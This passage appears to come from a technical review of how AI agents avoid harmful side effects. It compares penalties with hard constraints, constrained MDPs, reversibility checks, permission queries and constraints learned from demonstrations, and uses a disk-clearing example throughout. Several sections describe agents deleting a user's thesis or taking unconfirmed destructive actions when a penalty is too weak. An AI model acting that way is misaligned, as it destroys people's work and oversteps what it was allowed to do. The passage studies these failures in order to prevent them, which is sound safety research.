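Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate correct examples from the office, which raised its success on familiar kinds of task from 53% to 99%. Kovalenko and Redchych then continued the training with 7,580 pairs of actions. Both actions in a pair followed the same conversation, but one was right and the other was a mistake, such as deleting something without confirmation or guessing instead of asking. They compared three training objectives:

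- Unlikelihood training adds a penalty of −log(1 − *p*), averaged over the words or word fragments of the mistake, where *p* is the probability the model gives each one.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes mistakes less likely, but the pressure fades as they become much rarer than in a frozen copy of the model.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the right action more likely relative to the mistake.

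These objectives penalise the probability of particular actions instead of a measured change in the world. They therefore need no baseline, but somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. A control model was trained for the same number of extra steps on correct examples alone.

| Model | Familiar office tasks | Harder office tasks | Shop, with unseen tools | Unconfirmed destructive actions in 547 shop tasks |
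|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6% | 51.7% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Control | 99.4% | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.0% | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 |
| NPO | 99.0% | 77.4% | 71.3% | 16 |
| DPO | 99.4% | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 |

None of the three objectives beat the control at completing the harder office tasks or the shop tasks. DPO made the model more careful, with 5 unconfirmed destructive actions instead of 24, but the model completed far fewer shop tasks. Some of the losses came from penalties that spread to correct behaviour. In the office examples, handling items one by one counted as a mistake when a single command would do. After unlikelihood training, success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

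In two kinds of harder task, two contacts shared a first name. The agent had to ask which one the user meant before changing anything, and even a correct guess counted as a failure. Every version of Qwen3-4B scored 0% on both, including those trained on pairs in which guessing was the mistake. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that a model needs correct examples of asking to learn to do it. A penalty can make a guess less likely, but a model that hasn't learned to ask may make a different guess instead.

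Correct examples could have side effects too. When Kovalenko and Redchych added examples of declining a request that the available tools couldn't fulfil, the model got better at declining, but its unconfirmed destructive actions in the shop rose from 24 to 64. Including the effect labels in the tool descriptions, and renaming tools in some of the examples, reduced these actions only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. All the models in the study had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may learn more from the same examples. Results can also vary between training runs. When Kovalenko and Redchych repeated NPO with a different random seed, the model took 53 unconfirmed destructive actions instead of 16.

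## What each approach can express, and when a penalty can replace a constraint

A penalty makes a harmful action less attractive, so whether it prevents the harm depends on what else the agent could do. In the disk job, deleting the thesis without a backup scores 9. Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty P for deleting unsaved work. If the tape drive works, the agent can score 8 by making a backup first, so any P above 1 protects the thesis. If the drive is broken, the best harmless option is to compress the logs, which scores 5, so P must exceed 4. If the logs are gone too, the only harmless option is to do nothing, which scores 0, so P must exceed 9.

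| Situation | P must exceed | Agent with P = 2 | Agent with a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape and logs available | 1 | Backs the thesis up first | Backs the thesis up first |
| Tape drive broken | 4 | Deletes the thesis | Compresses the logs |
| Tape drive broken, logs gone | 9 | Deletes the thesis | Leaves the disk full |

A designer who tested a penalty of 2 on a machine with a working tape drive would see nothing wrong, but the same penalty fails when the drive breaks. The hard constraint protects the thesis in all three situations, though in the last one the job does not get done.

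A penalty of 10 would work as well as the constraint here. But if the designer later raises the reward for freeing the disk from 10 to 100, deletion scores 99 before the penalty, so the penalty has to exceed 99 to protect the thesis in the last situation.

### When a large enough penalty is a constraint

Designers of learning agents commonly put a large penalty on failure and hope that it acts as a constraint. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that a finite penalty is enough under four conditions:

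- The reward for a single step has an upper and a lower limit.
- Every action has a certain result.
- The agent starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever.
- Once failure has become inevitable, it happens within some fixed time.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if failure hasn't happened yet but can no longer be avoided. Its example is a car that hasn't hit a pedestrian yet but is too close to stop in time. An irrecoverable state is worse than the traps that Steinmetz and colleagues' planner looks for, because an agent in a trap may still be able to avoid harm by giving up its goal.

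Thomas and colleagues calculate a sufficient penalty by comparing the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one. Let *r*_max and *r*_min be the highest and lowest reward for one step, γ the discount factor, and *H* the largest number of steps between an unsafe action and the failure. After the failure, the agent loses *C* at every step forever. An unsafe action therefore earns at most *r*_max for *H* steps and −*C* from then on. A safe action lets the agent stay safe, so it earns at least *r*_min at every step. The safe action is certain to be better if

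[*r*_max(1 − γᴴ) − *C*γᴴ] / (1 − γ) < *r*_min / (1 − γ),

which simplifies to

*C* > (*r*_max − *r*_min) / γᴴ − *r*_max.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula gives these thresholds for *C*:

| Steps until failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 193 | 0.65 |

Above the threshold, the size of the penalty does not affect the best policy, because an agent with a safe option never incurs it. In the disk job, penalties of 10 and 10,000 lead to the same choices. This holds only when the agent can avoid the penalty altogether, so it does not apply to relative reachability and AUP, which also penalize harmless steps.

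Thomas and colleagues built the formula into a learning algorithm for simulated walking and running robots. The algorithm learns a model of the environment, predicts ten steps ahead, and recalculates *C* from the highest and lowest rewards so far. It earned about as much reward as other safe-learning methods and had far fewer safety violations, though still some. Their proof covers a cautious version that assumes the worst outcome possible under the learned model. In practice this version explored too little, so they used average predictions instead.

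Massiani and colleagues also point out that their proof assumes exact values for every state. A neural network only estimates those values, and changing its estimate for a dangerous state can also change its estimates for safe ones. It is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

### Why delay weakens a penalty

Suppose the agent incurs a penalty of 1,000 only when the owner notices that the thesis is missing, fifty steps after the deletion. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty counts as 1,000 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 5 when the agent makes its decision. That is enough to make the agent use the tape or compress the logs instead, since the thresholds are 1 and 4. If it can do neither, it deletes the thesis, because the threshold is then 9. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same penalty would count as 605 and protect the thesis in all three situations.

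If the delay before failure has no upper limit, no fixed penalty is large enough, so the proof requires failure to follow within a fixed time. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but a badly designed reward gives it 1 point per unit of time while it is falling off. In one version of the example, the penalty for hitting the floor has to exceed 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time, about 295 if it takes 5, and about 43,900 if it takes 10.

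They therefore advise designers to penalise the earliest event that makes the failure inevitable. For the robot this is leaving the shelf, and for the disk it is the deletion. A planner with a hard constraint doesn't have this problem, because a violation rules out a plan whether it happens at step 1 or step 50.

The threshold also changes when designers adjust the task reward. In another example from Massiani and colleagues, a satellite has to reach a stable position without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If the only reward is for being in that position, any penalty above zero keeps it safe. Designers often make learning easier by adding rewards that guide the agent towards its goal. When the satellite earned a reward for being at roughly the right distance, whatever its speed, the threshold rose to 111. When it instead lost points for moving fast and using its thruster, the threshold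 was 136.

### When some harm is acceptable

A fixed penalty is less suited to a limit such as "delete no more than five old files". Suppose an agent can delete ten files, four files or none, with task scores of 9, 3 and 0. An agent that obeys the limit deletes four. With a penalty of *c* per file, the three options score

9 − 10*c*, 3 − 4*c* and 0.

Deleting four files beats deleting none only if *c* is below 0.75, and beats deleting ten only if *c* is above 1. No value of *c* meets both conditions, so the agent never chooses to delete four files.

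Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, use an example with a continuous choice. A system picks a number *x* between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos *x*, subject to the constraint sin *x* ≤ ε. We can think of cos *x* as poor performance and sin *x* as harm. If ε = 0.5, the best permitted choice is *x* = π/6, where cos *x* is about 0.87. With a fixed penalty, the system minimises

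cos *x* + *c* sin *x*.

This curve arches upwards between its two ends, so its lowest point is always at an end. If *c* is below 1, the system picks π/2 and does twice the permitted harm. If *c* is above 1, it picks 0, which does no harm but gives the worst possible performance. If *c* is 1, the two ends are equally low.

A suitable weight exists if the agent loses more points with each further reduction in harm than with the one before. The file example doesn't meet this condition, because the agent loses 1 point for each of the first six files it spares but only 0.75 for each of the last four. Any penalty that makes it worth sparing the first six therefore makes it worth sparing all ten.

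### Constrained MDPs and adjustable weights

A constrained MDP keeps the limit separate from the reward. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to a limit on some other expected total, such as the number of files it deletes. Instead of fixing the penalty weight, the training program adjusts it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (harm − limit)),

where λ is the weight, or multiplier, and η sets how fast it changes. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent stays below it.

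The limit applies to an average, so an agent can exceed it in some jobs. In the file example, an agent could delete ten files in half of its jobs and none in the others. It would delete five per job on average and score 4.5, which is better than the 3 points for always deleting four. People who want no more than five deletions in any job have to set that limit for each job.

A fixed weight can't reliably produce this mixture either. At a weight of 0.9 per file, deleting ten and deleting none both score 0, so the agent has no reason to choose one mixture over another. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example in which the agent gains from an action that leads to failure, and the designer allows that action with a probability of 0.1. The agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking it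 is optimal, including those the designer has ruled out.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a patrol robot with the same difficulty. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. It can't stay at the base for two steps in a row. Suppose it earns 1 point per step at the base and *w* points per step in either region. If *w* is below 1, it returns to the base every other step, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If *w* is above 1, it enters one region and never leaves. If *w* is exactly 1, all policies score the same.

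No single setting of the weights is guaranteed to produce a good policy, so their agent keeps adjusting the weights after training. It learns what to do for every combination of weights, and the current weights are part of its state. If the agent neglects a region, that region's weight rises until the agent goes there. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the limits, and that the reward comes close to the best possible if the weights change slowly.

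Adjustable weights also solve the problem with cos *x* and sin *x*, but the simple update doesn't converge there, so Ramirez and colleagues had to damp it. They also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried came within one percentage point of this target, but with an adjustable weight, 15 of 20 values of η did. The classifier with an adjustable weight was 84% accurate, and the one with the fixed weight that came closest to the target was 74% accurate. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that works.

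Adjustable weights have a serious drawback when side effects are irreversible, because if λ starts at zero, it rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. This does no damage in a simulator, but on a real computer the agent may permanently destroy several theses before λ is large enough to stop it.

### The best policy and all the others

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, seem to contradict the proof that a penalty can replace a constraint. They show that a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can combine several objectives only by adding them up with fixed weights. It therefore can't give one objective absolute priority over another, except in trivial cases such as two objectives that always agree.

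Both results are correct because the papers use different standards. Massiani and colleagues require only that the best policy be the same under the penalty and the constraint, while Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies in the right order. Skalse and Abate chose the stricter standard because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters.

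Suppose the tape drive works and the penalty for deleting unsaved work is 10. One agent makes a backup in 90% of jobs and deletes the thesis without one in the other 10%. It scores 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (9 − 10) = 7.1 on average. Another agent always compresses the logs and scores 5. Someone whose first priority is keeping the thesis safe would prefer the second agent, but training with this penalty favours the first. A penalty of 100 reverses the order, but an agent that deletes the thesis in only 1% of jobs would still score about 7. However large the penalty is, an agent can outscore the safe one if it breaks the rule rarely enough.

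### Soft goals as action costs

A planner that supports only action costs can also represent penalties. In the compilation by Keyder and Geffner, a penalty P for having the thesis on neither disk nor tape becomes a soft goal worth P for having it on at least one of them. A plan that misses this goal must include a "forgo" action that costs P. The compiler also adds a zero-cost bookkeeping action for each way of satisfying the goal, one for disk and one for tape.

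Suppose that freeing the disk is itself a soft goal worth 10 points, and each real action costs 1. The compiled plans then cost:

| Plan | Real actions | Forgone goals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the thesis | 1 | P | 1 + P |
| Copy to tape, then delete | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Compress the logs | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The optimal plan is to delete the thesis if P is below 1. This threshold rises to 4 without the tape drive, and to 9 without the logs as well, as in the reward version. If freeing the disk were a hard goal and the tape and logs were gone, the planner would delete the thesis however large P was. The designer can make protecting the thesis a hard constraint by removing its "forgo" action, so that no plan can finish after losing the thesis.

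Keyder and Geffner conclude that soft goals add nothing that action costs can't express. Compiling soft goals into action costs is also practical. On 180 competition problems, the best planner with built-in support for soft goals found the optimal solution to 71, while the best ordinary planner solved 78 compiled versions. In another test, with planners that don't guarantee an optimal plan, the ordinary planner LAMA found the best plan or tied for it on 97 of 110 problems, compared with 34 for the best planner with built-in support.

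### Order, history and frequency

Some side effects depend on what the agent did earlier. A passenger may not mind if a self-driving car splashes through one puddle but object if it does so throughout the trip. A Markovian reward can't distinguish the tenth puddle from the first unless the state includes a count of earlier splashes.

Planners have the same problem and solve it by adding memory to the state, as TCORE does with the fluent that records whether a tape copy has existed. Percassi and Gerevini's method needs at most two extra fluents for each PDDL3 preference. A designer can add the same information to a learning agent's state, and an ordinary penalty can then depend on it. PDDL3's operators for order and repetition don't cover a rule such as "no more than 25% of the trip", so the domain model would need numerical counters.

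If nobody knows the rule in advance, the agent has to learn what to remember. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, train a small model for this purpose. A finite-state controller has a fixed number of internal nodes and moves between them as events occur. In the driving task it works as follows:

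1. After each step, a program written by the designers reports whether the car drove through a puddle, whether pedestrians were nearby, whether it was going fast and whether it has arrived.
2. The controller moves to another node, with probabilities that depend on its current node and the report.
3. At the end of the trip, it predicts whether the side effects were absent, mild or severe.

The controller learns these probabilities from past trips that people have labelled with one of the three categories. Each label applies to a whole trip, so people don't have to identify which puddle changed the category. The agent then plans in a constrained MDP whose state includes the controller's current node. One constraint limits how often each category of side effect may occur, and a slack limits how much task reward may be lost.

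In the driving task, driving fast through puddles on more than 25% of the route counted as a mild side effect, and splashing pedestrians counted as severe. In a box-pushing task, dirtying up to 25% of a rug was mild and dirtying more was severe. Controllers with four nodes classified about 67% of new trips correctly in both tasks. With seven nodes for driving and eight for box pushing, accuracy rose to about 90%. The training data were 300 driving trips and 75 box-pushing trips.

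Without the controller, an agent that ignored side effects caused severe ones in every driving trip and in 95% of the box-pushing runs. With it, the agent caused none in 10,000 simulated runs of either task. Box pushing required a slack of at least 20%, and the method found no solution with 15%.

An earlier method by Saisubramanian and colleagues, which links penalties to single actions, still caused severe side effects in at least 94% of runs in nearly every test. That method also divides the slack among all states, so this result doesn't show how much the memory itself helped. Wrapping the box to protect the rug meant giving up 5 points, but even with a total slack of 5, the agent could give up only 0.05 in any one state. The method therefore failed in a small test where history didn't matter and the agent had exact information about which actions did harm.

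### Degrees of harm and unavoidable risks

If every available plan breaks a hard constraint, the constraint can't be used to identify the least bad plan. Penalties and soft constraints can assign each kind of harm its own number. Srivastava and colleagues combine the two approaches by setting separate limits for mild and severe side effects.

A numerical penalty can't express every attitude to harm. Suppose one policy is certain to lose 1 file and another has a 1% chance of losing 100. With a penalty of 1 per file, both have an expected penalty of 1, but many people would prefer to lose one file for certain. Economists model this caution by making each further loss count for more than the last. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can scale the total this way across all possible courses of events. A designer could get round this for a particular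 task by adding a count of lost files to the state.

No policy can satisfy a constraint like "never lose the thesis" when every option carries some risk. Suppose copying the thesis to tape fails unnoticed once in 10,000 times, and compressing the logs crashes the disk once in a million times. Even if the agent does nothing, the disk may fail by itself. Classical planners avoid this problem only because their domain models leave out such risks.

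*ROSARL* (2023) instead defines a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, and looks for the smallest penalty that produces such a policy. That penalty depends partly on the size of the MDP. In the paper's simplest example, a penalty that is too small makes the agent deliberately enter the unsafe state to avoid getting stuck in another one. Under this definition, any reduction in risk outweighs any gain in reward, so the agent would compress the logs even if that took a year.

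People can instead set a limit, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the thesis in each job. The agent can then use the tape drive, but over 1,000 jobs at that limit, the chance of at least one loss is about 63%. A fixed penalty handles small risks more smoothly because it weighs each risk by its probability. With a penalty of 1,000 for losing the thesis, the risk of using the tape drive lowers the agent's expected score by only 0.1 points, so the agent still makes the backup and doesn't waste effort on negligible dangers. This works only if the penalty reflects how bad the loss is, rather than being an arbitrarily large number meant to imitate "never".

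### Keeping a way back

The rule "Always be able to undo what you have done" differs from an ordinary constraint because it concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. An agent can obey it without ever undoing anything.

PDDL3's operators belong to linear temporal logic, or LTL, which describes a single course of events. As Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, explains, one course of events can't show whether recovery was possible. Computation tree logic, or CTL, can state the rule because it also covers the courses of events that the agent could have chosen. Its formula is

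AG EF *init*.

AG means "in every state on every path", EF means "some path leads to", and *init* is the initial state. AG EF *init* therefore requires that the agent can return to the initial state from every state it can reach. Tripakis states the theorem that no LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF *p*, where *p* is any basic fact.

LTL cannot express that an agent is able to undo an action. For example, on each of two computers, an agent can move the thesis to tape and leave it there. On the first computer it can also copy the thesis back, but on the second it has no command for this. Everything that can happen on the second computer can also happen on the first, so any LTL formula that holds for every course of events on the first also holds for every course of events on the second. A formula expressing that the agent can undo the move would have to hold on the first computer and fail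 on the second, so no such LTL formula exists.

Ordinary rewards have a similar limitation. Skalse and Abate call tasks that depend on what is possible "modal". For any one environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent can't return and penalise each of them, but the list changes with the environment. If the tape drive can no longer restore files, the agent can't return from the state where the thesis is only on tape, although that state looks the same as before. Skalse and Abate prove that if a task truly depends on what is possible, no single ordinary reward expresses it in every environment.

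Penalties for lost reachability avoid this limitation because the agent calculates them from what it can do in its current environment. Klassen and colleagues' planner does the same when it checks which goals other agents could still reach.

### Testing whether an action can be undone

A planner can test whether an action is reversible by solving a second planning problem. If action *a* takes the agent from state *s* to state *s*′, the new problem starts in *s*′ and has *s* as its goal. The goal must specify the value of every fluent in *s*, including those that were false. If the planner finds a plan, that plan undoes the action. If it proves that no plan exists, the action is irreversible in *s*. If it runs out of time, reversibility remains unknown, and a cautious agent would treat the action as irreversible.

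Whether an action is reversible can depend on the state. Copying the thesis to a blank tape is reversible if the agent can wipe the tape. But if the tape held a colleague's backup, wiping it doesn't restore the backup. A test on a blank tape therefore doesn't show that copying is always reversible.

A quicker check can catch some irreversible actions without any search. If an action deletes a fluent that no action can add, the agent can't undo that action after taking it in a state where the fluent was true. However, the check misses many cases. If the agent has a command for restoring files from tape, the domain model contains an action that adds thesis-on-disk, so the check doesn't flag deleting the thesis, even when there is no tape copy to restore it from.

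For a small domain model, a program can find every state from which the agent can return to the initial state. It starts with a set containing only the initial state, then repeatedly adds every state from which one action leads to a state already in the set, until it finds no more. In the four-state version of the disk job, the set contains Full, Compressed and Taped but not Gone. The designer can then write an ordinary always constraint that keeps the agent inside the set. Each additional fluent can double the number of states, so for larger models the planner would have to test individual actions as it considers them, solving a new planning problem each time.

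## The work of specifying constraints and penalties

An agent can work out by planning ahead that it could never restore a deleted file, but not whether anyone wants the file. People have to supply that information, and each approach needs it in a different form.

| What people supply | Written constraints | Fixed penalty formula | Learned penalty function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the world | A fluent for everything worth protecting, and the correct effects of every action | A description of states and, for some methods, a model of what happens if the agent does nothing | Features that separate harmful actions from harmless ones |
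| What counts as harm | A list of prohibitions | A baseline, and a measure of deviation or a set of auxiliary rewards | Feedback on particular actions |
| How much it counts | Nothing if the constraint is hard, a cost per violation if it is soft | A penalty weight | Severity ratings, and a limit on lost task reward |

A designer who uses a penalty formula doesn't write a list of prohibitions, but may still have to specify what the agent should protect. Suppose a disk holds a thesis and a junk file, and the agent can free enough space by deleting either one but can restore neither. Each file either exists or doesn't, which makes four possible states, and at the start the agent can reach all of them. Deleting either file makes two of the four unreachable. With a discount factor of 1, relative reachability therefore gives both deletions a penalty of 2/4 = 0.5, and the agent deletes whichever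 file takes less effort. To protect the thesis, the designer has to identify it in the penalty, either by giving more weight to the states in which it exists or by choosing auxiliary rewards that depend on it.

A learned penalty function gets this information from human feedback. But as Saisubramanian and colleagues point out, tolerance for side effects varies from user to user. Feedback from one person may therefore not suit another.

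### Asking instead of listing

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) shifts part of this work to the agent, which asks the user about possible side effects before it acts. The agent describes the world by features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open, and sorts them into three groups: free features, which it may change; locked features, which it must never change; and unknown features, which it may or may not be allowed to change. It treats every unknown feature as locked until the user gives permission to change it.

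To find the best policy under this rule, the agent solves an optimisation problem. Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the expected discounted number of times that it takes action *a* in state *s*. The agent maximises

Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) · *r*(*s*, *a*),

subject to *x*(*s*, *a*) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. The values of *x* must also agree with the transition probabilities. This is a hard constraint, so nobody has to choose a penalty weight.

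In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. It could dirty a carpet, move boxes that may contain something fragile, or open doors. To avoid asking about everything, it first works out which features could affect its plans:

1. It assumes that it may change every unknown feature. The best policy crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. It locks the carpet and plans again. The best policy now moves box 1 and opens door 2, so both are relevant.
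3. It locks the carpet and box 1. The best policy moves box 2 and opens door 2.
4. It locks the carpet and both boxes. The best policy walks round the boxes and opens door 2.
5. It locks the carpet and door 2, and finds that it can't reach the switch.

The four relevant features have 16 combinations, but the robot needs to plan for only these five. Locking box 1 alone, for example, makes no difference, because the best policy crosses the carpet and doesn't touch the boxes. The robot never asks about box 3 or door 3, since no policy it might choose would change them.

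Suppose that the agent already has a safe policy and may interrupt the user once, with a question about *k* features. Let *u*(*Q*, *C*) be the value of the best policy it can safely follow after asking about the features in *Q*, if *C* is the set of features the user would allow it to change. The maximum regret of a question is

MR(*Q*) = max [*u*(*Q*′, *C*) − *u*(*Q*, *C*)],

where the maximum covers every other question *Q*′ about *k* features and every possible *C*. The agent asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes an earlier use of this criterion, to choose questions about rewards.

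Suppose the agent in the disk job knows that it may compress the logs and that some copy of the thesis must exist. It doesn't know whether it may take the thesis off the disk, write to the tape or empty a downloads folder. Compressing the logs scores 5. Emptying the folder takes three actions and scores 7. Moving the thesis to tape scores 8 but requires permission to change two features. If the agent can ask about two features, it compares three questions.

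| The agent asks about | Worst case | Best score after another question | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis and tape | The user would allow changes only to the folder | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Thesis and folder | The user would allow changes to the thesis and tape, but not the folder | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Tape and folder | The same | 8 | 5 | 3 |

It therefore asks about the thesis and the tape. This may be a poor choice, because maximum regret doesn't depend on how likely each answer is. If the user would agree to empty the folder with probability 0.9, and to each of the other changes with probability 0.3, a question that includes the folder gives an average score of 5 + 2 × 0.9 = 6.8, while asking about the thesis and tape gives 5 + 3 × 0.09 = 5.27.

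The example also needs a separate feature for whether a copy of the thesis exists. Without one, permission to take the thesis off the disk would allow the agent to delete it.

There are 210 possible questions about 4 of 10 relevant features. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm usually avoids comparing them all. It starts with one question, finds the policy the agent would most regret being unable to follow, and adds the features changed by that policy to a pool. It then considers only questions about features in the pool, and skips those it can prove are no better than one already examined. When the pool stops growing, the best question found is the best overall.

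Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,500 simulated grids of 6 × 6 cells, each with 10 carpets in random places and at least one route that avoided them. It always matched an exhaustive search. A greedy method did about as well when the agent could ask about only a few carpets, but did worse when it could ask about more, with the largest difference at 4 of 10 relevant carpets. When the agent could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions worked well. When the researchers assumed a fixed probability that the user would permit each change, and measured average regret instead, their algorithm still beat the greedy one unless that probability was close to 0 or 1. No people took part, so the tests don't show whether users would understand the questions or answer them correctly.

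The agent can also ask whether it may change something temporarily, as Weld and Etzioni's restore constraints allow. With this option, the robot using the greedy method asked whether it could open door 2 and whether it could do so if it closed the door afterwards. Using the minimax method, it asked about the door and the carpet. Closing the door takes only one more step, so the robot has more to gain from finding out about the carpet.

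### When the agent knows no safe policy

In the example with the switch, every route changes something the robot is unsure about, so it starts without a safe policy. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) gives a method for this case, in which the robot asks the user about one feature at a time. It can stop when the user has permitted all the changes that one policy for reaching the goal requires, or when every such policy requires a change the user has forbidden. In the second case, it tells the user it can't do the job safely.

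The order in which a robot asks for permissions affects how many questions it needs. Suppose both routes to a switch go through the same closed door, after which one crosses a red rug and the other a blue rug. The user will allow the robot to open the door with probability 0.5, and to dirty each rug with probability 0.6. If the robot asks about the door first, a refusal rules out both routes at once, and it needs 1.7 questions on average. If it starts with a rug, because the user is more likely to allow that than opening the door, it needs 2.24.

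Zhang and colleagues' method favours questions whose answers are likely to bring the robot closer to either conclusion. In simulated grids with 10 to 14 carpets, it needed nearly as few questions as the optimal strategy, which took about 41 seconds to choose each question with 14 carpets. However, somebody must also supply a probability for each answer.

The two querying methods, like the planners, can't protect against effects that the agent's model leaves out. Saisubramanian and colleagues also object that stopping whenever a side effect is unavoidable makes an agent unsuitable for people who would accept some damage to get the job done.

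In Saisubramanian and colleagues' method for changing the environment, the agent gives a helper examples of how it would do the task. The helper uses these examples to predict the damage and makes a small change, such as moving the rug. The agent doesn't need information about the side effect, but the helper has to predict the agent's behaviour correctly from the examples.

### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

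People who find a rule hard to state may still follow it. An agent can study how they do a task and infer either a reward that explains their behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning) or a constraint they seem to obey. The choice between a reward and a constraint matters most when the agent moves to a new task.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an example like this one to show that a penalty inferred in one environment may not keep an agent safe in another. One path to a goal earns 2 points but passes through an unsafe state, while a safe path earns 1 point, and a demonstrator takes the safe path. An agent might infer a penalty of 1.5 for the unsafe state, which reduces the value of the first path to 0.5. In a new environment, the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. The unsafe path is now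 worth 1 after the same penalty, so the agent takes it. An agent that had inferred a ban on the unsafe state would still take the safe path.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four grid worlds. In the new versions, the agent moved at random 10% of the time instead of 5%, and the reward for reaching the goal was 2 to 15 times as high. The inferred penalties led to unsafe behaviour, while the inferred constraints kept the agent safe and let it collect about as much reward as an expert. These tests favoured constraints, because a much larger reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. The proof of safety covers only hard constraints, and only actions that are unsafe in both the old and the new environment.

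Constraints also took more data to learn. Yue and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples needed to learn constraints has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

Most methods for inferring constraints also require someone to supply the demonstrator's reward. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour. For example, someone who always walks round a rug may be obeying a rule against stepping on it, or may prefer that route for its view from the window.

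Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid this requirement. Their method, CoCoRL, summarises each demonstration πᵢ as a list **f**(πᵢ) of expected totals, such as the time a car spends too close to others. It then permits any policy π whose totals are a weighted average of those in the demonstrations:

**f**(π) = Σ λᵢ **f**(πᵢ), where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

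If every demonstration keeps within certain limits on these totals, so does any average of them. Suppose one person frees disk space by deleting 4 old files and another does it by compressing 6 logs. The agent may delete 2 files and compress 3 logs, but not delete 5 files. Doing nothing is also forbidden, because nobody has demonstrated that it is acceptable.

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in grids with limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells. It stayed safe with the original goals, with new goals, and when the agent no longer made random moves. None of the methods based on inferred rewards learned safe policies. In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns at an intersection and then had to go straight. It also learned among defensive drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. It was safe in both tests, but needed about 200 demonstrations to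 earn high rewards. When it couldn't find an acceptable policy, the car stopped before the intersection. Cars that used inferred rewards usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to others. They broke more rules when the task changed, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

The driving demonstrations came from an optimisation program instead of people, and all of them obeyed the rules. With CoCoRL, people did not have to set the limits, but the designers still had to choose the features, which included speed, crashes and leaving the road.

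Other studies report mixed results on whether learned constraints transfer to new robots or tasks. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), constraints learned with a simulated four-legged robot also worked for a simpler robot and for a four-legged one with two disabled legs. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) reports a noticeable drop in performance when constraints were transferred between tasks. Constraints learned from a pushing task made an agent safer when it only had to reach a goal, but they were too strict and reduced its reward.

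*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) gives one reason for such problems. Careful demonstrators avoid both accidents and any state from which an accident is inevitable, so an agent that learns from them learns to avoid both. But the states that make an accident inevitable depend on the machine, so a following distance learned from small cars may be too short for a heavy truck.

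Demonstrations of several tasks can help the agent tell forbidden actions from those that people didn't take only because one task gave them no reason to. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) gives conditions under which constraints learned this way guarantee safety in new tasks.

Inferred constraints seem to transfer better than inferred rewards, especially when the new task gives more reward for breaking a rule. The evidence comes mostly from small grids and simulators, and it is weaker for cases where the machine itself changes.

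### Tuning a weight or stating a limit

People can check whether an agent kept to a limit of five deleted files, but a penalty weight of 0.9 per file doesn't set a limit they can check. Designers often have to train the system repeatedly to find a weight that produces the result they want.

Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. With a fixed penalty, it took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of the target without removing more parameters than necessary. The first two runs used a penalty weight that was too low and one that was too high, and the other five narrowed the range. A method with an adjustable weight can meet the target in one run, which takes less than 2% longer than a run with a fixed penalty.

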